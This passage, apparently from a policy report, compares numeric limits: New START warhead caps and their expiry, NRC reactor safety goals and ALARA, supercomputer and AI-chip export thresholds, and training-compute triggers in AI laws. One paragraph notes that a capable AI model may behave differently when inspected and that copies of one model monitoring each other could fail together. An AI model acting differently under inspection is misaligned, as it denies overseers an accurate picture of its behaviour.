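Later treaties limited warheads directly. START counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, however many it actually carried. Under New START, which took effect in February 2011, the two countries declared the actual number on each missile, and inspectors could pick a missile and check the number. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, as NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports.

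Bombers were an exception. Each one counted as a single warhead toward the limit of 1,550, although a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The negotiators chose this rule because bombers normally sit on the runway without nuclear weapons, so inspectors would have nothing to count, and because bombers are too slow to be much use in a surprise attack. But the rule meant that the limit did not reflect how many weapons bombers could carry. The limit also left out warheads in storage and all short-range weapons.

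The two governments published their totals, which show how closely they followed the limit:

| Warheads counted under New START | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 (treaty takes effect) | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| September 2016 | 1,367 | 1,796 |
| February 2018 (deadline for meeting the limit) | 1,350 | 1,444 |
| September 2022 | 1,420 | 1,549 |

Russia started below the limit of 1,550 warheads, went well above it while replacing old missiles, and then cut its total by 352 in the 17 months before the deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the treaty. By 2022 Russia was one warhead below the limit. The United States stayed further below, and to comply with the treaty it often loaded its submarine missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. The limit thus changed what both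 countries deployed, but both could reverse the change without building new missiles.

### After New START expired

The limits in New START outlasted the inspections used to check them, which stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, then told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that if the treaty expired, "We'll just do a better agreement", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. New START expired on 5 February 2026. The next day a senior American official told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate,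 RFE/RL reported. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

Those six months ended in August without a new agreement. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. Russia and its allies declared in November that they regretted the failure of Putin's offer, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Later that month Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but the account of the meeting by Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, mentions no new limit. (Sputnik, which published both articles,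 is a Russian state outlet.)

The United States and Russia could each add hundreds of warheads within a few years, according to analysts quoted in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could increase the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to at most 800, and the average on each submarine missile from four or five to eight. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could get ahead in a race to add warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

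Neither country appears to have done this on a large scale so far, but ten months is too short to tell whether the number had stopped mattering. Reloading the American land-based missiles would take money, staff and time that the country's delayed modernisation programme can't easily spare. It would also be hard for outsiders to detect, now that there are no inspections or declarations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, both governments seem ready to deploy more. They have clearly lost the ability to predict each other's forces, so each must now plan using more pessimistic guesses.

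The American demand to include China makes it harder to replace the old ceiling. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a Defense Department estimate that China has just over 600 warheads in total and will have 1,000 by 2030. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would allow China to more than double its arsenal. A ceiling near China's current level would require the United States and Russia to cut their deployed warheads by more than half. Unequal ceilings would revive the argument over status that Japan had with the United States and Britain in the 1930s.

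## Safety goals for nuclear power and limits on radiation dose

Governments can't observe the risk of a reactor meltdown the way they can count missile silos or measure explosions, because meltdowns are too rare. A regulator would need about 30,000 years of reactor operation without a meltdown to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that reactors melt down less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The world's roughly 440 reactors would take about 68 years to accumulate that much operation between them. Regulators who wanted a numeric goal for this risk therefore had to rely on calculations.

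### How the Reactor Safety Study estimated the odds

The US government published the first thorough calculation, the Reactor Safety Study, in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, which is usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. His team examined two American plants in detail and applied the results to the 100 reactors the country expected to have.

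The team began with a fault that might start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and drew an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. For each system they drew a second diagram, a fault tree, which traced its failure back to individual valves, pumps, switches and mistakes by operators. Industrial records gave failure rates for many of these parts, so the team could multiply along each branch:

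frequency of a meltdown by this route = frequency of the first fault × chance that system 1 fails × chance that system 2 fails × …

If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, this route leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team added up all the routes and estimated one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about one per 3,000. They expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none. According to the study's Executive Summary, the yearly chance that an American would die in an accident at one of the 100 reactors was 1 in 5 billion, and the reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people at once.

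Multiplying the failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps and each fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or a repeated maintenance error, both will fail about one time in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they can learn very little about how often it happens from records of single pumps.

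### The withdrawal of the summary

In July 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in September 1978 that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But they couldn't tell whether the estimated accident odds were too high or too low, and they concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Their reasons included common-cause failures, limited data on some components, and guesswork about how operators behave in an emergency. They also found that the Executive Summary described the study poorly. Its comparison with meteorites, for instance, counted only early deaths and left out the cancers that would appear years later.

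On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. The NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the statement to Congress the same day. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told the NRC's staff to send Lewis's report to everyone known to have received the original study, and to distribute the two only together from then on. The NRC did not disown the whole study, as it explained to one correspondent. But a few days after the withdrawal, the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, told viewers that some of the government's reassurance about nuclear safety had been unfounded.

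Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that regulators had focused on. The study was therefore a good guide to how accidents happen, even though its overall odds were much less certain than the summary implied.

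### A tenth of one percent

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island made the recommendations that led the NRC to write safety goals, according to Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. The Electric Power Research Institute and the reactor company General Atomic had proposals too, which the NRC describes in its history of the goals. The NRC published trial goals in 1983 and adopted a final version in 1986. An NRC staff paper gives the two quantitative goals:

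- **Early deaths.** An average person near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
- **Cancer.** For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

Americans at the time had about a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer. At 0.1 percent of those risks, the goals came to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. The 0.1 percent figure is a convention with no scientific basis, and many people in the industry argued for 1 percent. But it is fairly easy to explain, because it compares the risk from a reactor with risks that people already live with.

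To check a plant against these goals, analysts must estimate how often the core would melt, how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how quickly people would leave. Each step adds uncertainty. The NRC therefore uses a simpler supporting figure of no more than one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, and many other countries use a limit on core damage as their main goal. Callan (1998), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, and later Travers presented possible revisions to the commissioners, but the core-damage figure remained a supporting one.

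The NRC made all these figures aims rather than licence conditions, mainly because it didn't trust the calculations enough to base a decision about a single plant on them. American reactor licences go through public hearings, so if a licence had depended on a figure of one in 10,000, lawyers for both sides could have argued over every component in the fault tree. In 1983 the NRC barred people from litigating the goals in its hearings and told its staff to judge plants only by its existing engineering rules.

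Later disagreements support that decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, pointed to two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. Watts Bar's calculated accident risk was originally about 13 times Sequoyah's, but only twice as high after some recalculation. The new figure may well have been better, but an owner who had to meet a legal limit would have had a strong reason to keep recalculating until the plant passed, which would be a Goodhart effect.

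The goals still influenced decisions. The NRC used them in its guidelines for deciding whether to make owners improve existing plants, so they helped to define when a plant was safe enough to leave alone. Since 1998 the NRC has also considered requests for changes that slightly increase a plant's core-damage risk, and it accepts larger increases from plants whose total risk is below one in 10,000. This is a mild permission effect, since owners below that figure have some room to add risk, though the NRC limits how much a single change can add.

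### Comparing the figure with the record

If all 440 reactors were at the supporting figure, we would expect 440 ÷ 10,000 = 0.044 core-damage events a year, or one about every 23 years. An event that is unlikely at any one reactor is therefore quite likely to happen somewhere in the fleet within a working lifetime. The figure doesn't limit this collective risk. If the number of reactors doubled, the interval would fall to about 11 years, even though every reactor still met the same standard. Nardo's AI target doesn't limit collective risk either, because it applies to each model separately.

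The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of one event per 10,000 reactor-years would have produced about two events. How the actual record compares depends on which events are counted.

| What counts as an event | Events | Reactor-years per event |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 6,700 |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents | 5 | 4,000 |
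| The same, plus three smaller partial meltdowns (Fermi 1 in the US and two at Saint-Laurent in France) | 8 | 2,500 |

Defenders of the industry's record usually count accidents rather than melted cores. They often leave out Chernobyl because Western regulators would not have licensed its design, and they point out that owners have improved their plants after each disaster. Critics reply that the goal is a rate per reactor, so the three cores that melted at Fukushima in 2011 count as three events, and they object to excluding the worst accidents after the fact.

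The choice of how to count accidents matters because, with two events expected, chance alone would produce three or more about 32 percent of the time, but five or more only about 5 percent. That calculation assumes independent events, though, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The record is worse than the NRC's figure however the accidents are counted, but there have been too few accidents to prove that the typical reactor fails to meet it. The figure covers only American reactors, which have had one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. They have had none since the NRC began work on the goals.

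Fukushima is stronger evidence of flaws in the risk calculations than of flaws in the safety goal. Before the accident, Japanese risk studies concentrated on failures inside the plant and gave little attention to tsunamis. The 2011 tsunami flooded the backup power for several reactors at once, the kind of common-cause failure that Lewis's group had considered very hard to quantify.

### What the calculations needed

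Reactors contain many standard parts, such as valves, pumps and diesel generators. Thousands of similar parts run in power stations and other industrial plants, and operators test them regularly, so engineers know roughly how often they fail. A reactor's design also stays largely fixed for decades, so engineers can list the ways its cooling might fail and redo the risk calculation when the owner changes something.

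Only some of the evidence used to estimate a reactor's risk has an equivalent in AI. Data-centre hardware has known failure rates, and developers can measure how often a model breaks a particular rule in a particular test. But engineers can't yet divide a large neural network into parts with known functions and failure rates, and its developer may replace it within months. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Unlike a valve, a capable model may also behave differently when it is being inspected. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a thousand of them checking one another could all fail together, like two pumps in the same flooded basement. A probability goal for AI would therefore need some other basis for the estimate.

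Studying near misses may be the easiest part of the nuclear method to copy. After the Lewis review, the NRC began to study precursors, events that could have led to core damage if something else had also gone wrong. A 1982 study found 169 of them between 1969 and 1979, and estimated from them that core damage would occur once in every 220 to 590 reactor-years. This rate was far higher than Rasmussen's estimate, and industry reviewers thought it much too high. Even so, the analysts had real events to argue about. Shared reports of serious AI incidents, which the signatories of the September Call want, could provide similar evidence, though someone would still have to judge how close each incident had come to disaster.

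### A dose limit with a duty to stay below it

The safety goals are mostly about accidents. For the small radiation doses people receive from the normal operation of nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories, regulators combine a limit with a second rule that directly addresses the permission effect.

In the United States, the annual dose limit is 100 millirem for a member of the public and 5,000 for an adult radiation worker. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the lowest doses. Under this model, the dose limit, like the 2°C goal, doesn't mark a boundary between safety and danger. Regulators therefore also require exposures to be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Under such a requirement, the three cleanest parties in the earlier example of a shared limit could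 not move up to 10 units just because the limit allowed it.

"Reasonably" allows for cost. The NRC values a person-rem (1,000 millirem received by one person, or the same total spread over several) at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. It gets this figure by multiplying the value it places on preventing one death, about $9 million, by the estimated chance that the dose will cause a fatal cancer. A plant should therefore install a $40,000 radiation shield if it would save ten workers 1,000 millirem each (10 person-rem, worth $52,000), but need not if it would save them only 500 millirem each (5 person-rem, worth $26,000).

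Actual doses are far below the limits. The NRC cites studies of airborne emissions from 412 facilities, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to judge the NRC's rules. The table compares the studies' results with the limit and with the level the NRC uses to control such emissions. The last column uses the NRC's assumption that each rem adds 5 in 10,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer.

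| Dose to a member of the public | Millirem a year | Added lifetime risk after 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 100 | 0.35% |
| Proposed control level for emissions | 25 | 0.09% |
| Current control level for emissions | 10 | 0.035% |
| Most of the 412 facilities | 1 or less | 0.0035% or less |

A few facilities came close to 10 millirem, but none exceeded it. About 20 percent of Americans die of cancer anyway. The NRC's cancer goal is a tenth of one percent of that, or 0.02 percent. Someone who spent a lifetime at the legal dose limit would face about 17 times that risk. The comparison is rough, because the goal covers the average person near a plant and the limit covers the most exposed one, but it shows why regulators wanted something in addition to the limit.

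Workers' doses follow a similar pattern. At American nuclear power plants, workers with a measurable dose now receive roughly 100 millirem a year on average, which is about 2 percent of their limit and several times less than in the 1970s. ALARA probably contributed to these low doses, but nobody can say how much. Plants also save money by keeping doses down, because work in high-radiation areas requires more surveys and tighter access controls.

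### The complaint that the duty has no end

Critics say ALARA doesn't specify when a dose is low enough. The NRC itself now argues that people have often applied the duty "without a reasonable stopping point", feeling that they must use any available way to reduce a dose. Companies' own spending thresholds vary widely and are generally well above $5,200 per person-rem. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026), Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker who wears full protective gear and a respirator to avoid a small dose. The gear slows the worker down and may cause heat stress, which could do more harm than the radiation.

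Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that ALARA already allows such trade-offs, and that its opponents mistake it for a duty to reduce doses at any cost. The NRC took a similar view in 2021, when it rejected petitions to abolish ALARA and explained that compliance did not require the lowest possible dose. Both sides therefore agree on what the duty is supposed to mean. The NRC's case for abolishing it depends on how companies and inspectors apply it, and a clearer rule about cost might have solved that problem.

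An AI agreement could copy this pairing, for example by capping training compute and requiring further risk reduction where the cost is reasonable. But radiation regulators can put a price on reducing dose because they have a common unit of harm, the person-rem. Without an AI equivalent, developers and inspectors would have even more trouble agreeing on what was reasonable.

### The American plan to drop ALARA

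On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, which the order criticised as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). He also told it to consider "determinate" limits, under which any dose below the limit would be acceptable. AIP reported that the Energy Department, which regulates its own nuclear sites, removed ALARA from its rules before the NRC acted, and that reactions in Congress and among experts were mixed.

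In July 2026, the NRC proposed deleting ALARA from its regulations but keeping the linear model, because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It also rejected a pure pass-or-fail limit for cancer risk. The NRC noted one recent analysis suggesting that a safe threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1,000 millirem, far below the workers' yearly limit. The NRC thus had no scientific basis for the kind of exact line that the president had asked it to consider.

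The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", which is essentially a series of trigger thresholds. Employers already have to train workers who may receive more than 100 millirem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 500. Further measures would apply as doses approached the limit. For the public, companies could ignore projected doses below 25 millirem a year and compare costs with benefits above that, using the $5,200 figure. This would supply the missing stopping point, but companies would no longer have to consider reducing public doses already projected to be below 25 millirem.

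The proposal would also loosen some numbers. The control level for emissions would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year, and a company could ask for a higher level, still below 100, if reducing emissions cost too much. Under certain conditions, workers could exceed the annual dose limit if their total dose over several years stayed within bounds.

When it announced the plan, the NRC (2026) said that it was not lowering the safety standard, and it expects doses to stay far below the limits. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told McDermott that plants would not "let everything run up to the limits". Plants may well keep doses low to save money. But the NRC once declined to cut the workers' limit to the international recommendation of 2,000 millirem a year on average, partly because actual doses were already lower. If ALARA helped keep doses low, removing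 it weakens the case for leaving the limit at 5,000. Higley thinks the United States may need to adopt the international figure if ALARA is removed.

The NRC expects its proposal to save industry about $9.5 million a year, though it could not quantify every effect. That is a small sum across all the reactors, hospitals and other users of radioactive material that the rules cover. Either ALARA costs less than its critics suggest, or the NRC expects most companies to make few changes.

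ALARA remains in the NRC's rules for now. In March 2026 officials said they were on course to meet the president's deadline of 23 November for final rules, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But public comments on the radiation proposal closed only on 31 August, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the final rule for 17 February 2027. The higher control level for emissions also depends on the EPA accepting that it still leaves the "ample margin of safety" required by the Clean Air Act.

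## Limits on computing power in export controls and AI laws

Governments that set numeric limits on computing power have had to keep changing them, whereas regulators can leave a radiation dose limit alone for decades. The United States set and then revised such limits for computer exports in the 1990s and for AI chips from 2022. Since 2023, lawmakers have also used training compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny.

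### Seven increases in ten years

After the Cold War, American companies wanted to sell powerful computers abroad, but the US government worried that buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence for anything above a set limit. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and for those years the table shows the limit for civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. The table follows *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

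| Year | Highest rating sold without a licence (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7× |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7× |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8× |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4× |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because by 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that had defined a supercomputer in 1992.

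But they had some choice about how far to raise the limit, and they mostly followed the market. A law passed in 1997 required the president to justify each increase to Congress by assessing what foreign buyers could already get elsewhere, what military uses the faster machines had and how those uses would affect national security. *Export Controls* (2000), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the two reports sent that year covered only some of the military uses and did not explain how the increases would affect national security.

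Supporters of the 2002 increase expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, to become widely available. According to IT World Canada, GAO later asked ten companies and found only one, Unisys, with such a machine. Officials had raised the limit to match a product that hardly anyone was selling, much as Israel's government lowered its red line for Lake Kinneret whenever the water approached it.

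Some buyers broke the rules. The United States refused to license computers for Russian nuclear work, but Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines and installed them at the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

### Why clusters broke the measure

The limit applied to each computer, but a buyer could link many small computers into a cluster and run one large calculation across them. If ratings simply added up, 35 machines of 2,000 MTOPS would make a 70,000 MTOPS system, and none of the machines would need a licence. GAO found that people had already built clusters that powerful from ordinary parts when the limit for China was 28,000 MTOPS. One cluster in its report was at a research centre in India, a country the limits were supposed to restrain.

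Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a supercomputer's software handled. They also said people all over the world, including in China and India, knew how to build one. Raising the limit to 70,000 would not have helped, because anyone could add more machines.

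MTOPS was also a poor way to rank single computers. It measured a processor's theoretical speed and ignored how fast data could reach it. It also gave credit for operations on short numbers, which cheap home computers had learned to do very quickly to play video and sound. This overstated the scientific power of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

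President Clinton said in January 2001 that he would rather end the controls, because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 law prevented him. Supporters of MTOPS answered that an imperfect measure everyone understood was better than none.

The replacement, in 2006, was adjusted peak performance:

rating = 0.9 × (speed of vector processors) + 0.3 × (speed of all other processors)

Speed here means trillions of operations per second on 64-bit numbers. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once, counted three times as much as other processors because they were expensive, specialised and especially useful for weapons research. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. The United States and Japan proposed the formula, and the 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, accepted it unanimously.

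The formula counted only one unit of an ordinary cluster joined by Ethernet, however many units the cluster had. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates ratings for two machines built from processors of the same speed. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 processors, joined by Cray's own network, rates 1.6, about twice the limit. An Ethernet cluster of 256 four-processor units would have the same number of processors but rate 0.006, less than one percent of the limit.

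This was because the Cray's faster network makes it better at calculations whose parts depend on one another, and because the bureau conceded that it could not control parts that everyone could buy. Chinese clusters were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world. The new measure therefore better reflected what the government could stop, but it no longer described how much computing power a country had. The limit also went out of date, as such limits usually do. Wassenaar members raised it after their 2009 meeting and again in 2015, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

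The 2006 formula also measured the wrong thing for AI. Officials had removed operations on shorter numbers from the measure because they considered them a distraction, so a processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers rates zero. But developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the bureau restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The rule used a new score, later called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The rule applied to a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

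The exchange speed, or interconnect speed, mattered because developers train a large model across thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave those chips idle part of the time. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that met just one. Nvidia slowed the links on its two restricted chips without changing their AI computing speed, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

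| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Restricted under 2022 rule | Restricted under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia did nothing illegal. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* describes the A800 and H800 as replacements for products that Nvidia could no longer sell in China. Designers of the treaty cruisers had similarly given up armour to stay within 10,000 tons, but Nvidia gave up less. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept computing while data moved between them.

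The bureau rewrote the rule a year later. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it had concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It dropped the interconnect figure, so a score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a data-centre chip. It also limited performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as Export Compliance Daily quoted the bureau. A data-centre chip that scores at least 1,600 is also restricted if its density is 5.92 or more.

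Density is harder to game than the score because splitting a chip into smaller ones doesn't change it. Suppose a chip scores 6,400 on 800 square millimetres, a density of 8. Four smaller chips that each score 1,600 on 200 square millimetres still have a density of 8. The designer can avoid the controls by making chips that score less than 1,600, but the buyer then needs a lot of them. Spreading the same performance over a larger area also works, but it makes the chip more expensive.

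The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) also announced a buffer zone. Exporters had to notify the government before selling China certain chips just below the limit, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. For most data-centre chips, the zone started at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the zone.

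The H20 was much slower at training than the H100 but had very fast memory, which helps a trained model answer questions. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, because of its memory and interconnect speeds, but relented a few months later.

The government has since loosened the limits considerably. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, still requires a licence for China but ends the presumption of refusal for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. To qualify, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

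The rule that set the 21,000 limit names the chips it was meant to let through, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X scores 20,800, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The 2022 limit of 4,800 was similarly just below the A100's score of 4,992. In both cases, officials seem to have decided which products to allow and then chosen a number that separated them from the rest. That is a reasonable way to write a rule, but it doesn't establish the level of computing power at which danger begins.

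In November 2026 the US government tightened its rules again to cover data centres that rent out computing power. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that a new rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The restrictions now depend on who controls the data centre as well as on what the chip can do.

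### Training compute in AI laws

AI laws use training compute as a trigger rather than a limit.

| Law or order | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties apply since August 2025 | European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Commerce Department, while in force |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶, and over $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 | A state agency, from 2027 |
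| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | State legislature, with yearly advice from officials |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | State legislature |

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue to the European Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it seems dangerous enough. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new law.

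President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of safety tests. This threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department defined a better one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had crossed it by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

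The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use its 10²⁶ threshold. Nothing about either state makes that the right level. Legislators probably reused it because companies and lawyers already knew it, as one would expect with a focal point.

An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have covered any model that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This would have kept the threshold tied to capability as algorithms improved, but developers would have had to predict, before training a model, how well it would perform compared with an older one. The legislature replaced this test with thresholds based on the number of operations and cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and in his veto message he questioned whether the state should regulate systems based on cost and computation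 or on their risks.

### How many models cross the thresholds

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, only a handful of models exceeded it. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 a year later. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10²⁶.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028:

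| Threshold (FLOP) | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast starts from the total computing power used for AI worldwide, which it projects will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. The forecast assumes that 40 percent of the total will go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. It then divides this share among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and counts the models above each threshold.

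Training compute is concentrated in the largest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90 percent of it. When the largest model uses 10²⁷ operations, models within a factor of ten of it use at least 10²⁶, so nearly all training compute goes to models that exceed both thresholds. Kumar and Manning therefore expect the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year.

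The forecast's total differs from the number of models that the EU will regulate. It includes models released only in China, and it may include image and video generators that the AI Act doesn't cover. It leaves out companies that modify someone else's model enough to take on duties of their own. The data also cover only notable models, which probably makes the median too low. Epoch AI separately projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. That is roughly in line with the forecast, which would require the number to grow by a factor of 2.7 in two years.

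A threshold that once covered only the few most advanced models in the world will therefore soon cover much of the industry. An office staffed to study ten models closely can't study 165 as closely.

### How the same number comes to mean less

At the same time, models below the threshold are becoming more capable, so the law can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. This happens in three ways.

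**Algorithms become more efficient.** If developers need three times less compute each year to reach the same capability, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 takes 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³, in 2026. A developer could then match the models that worried the EU's negotiators using 27 times less compute than the threshold. With a twofold yearly gain it would be eight times less, and with a tenfold gain a thousand times less. The threshold would no longer require anyone to examine such a model, and the fixed caps in draft AI treaties would, for the same reason, permit dangerous training.

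DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat GPT-4 on many tests with about a sixth of the training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but no one would notice it from the compute figure alone.

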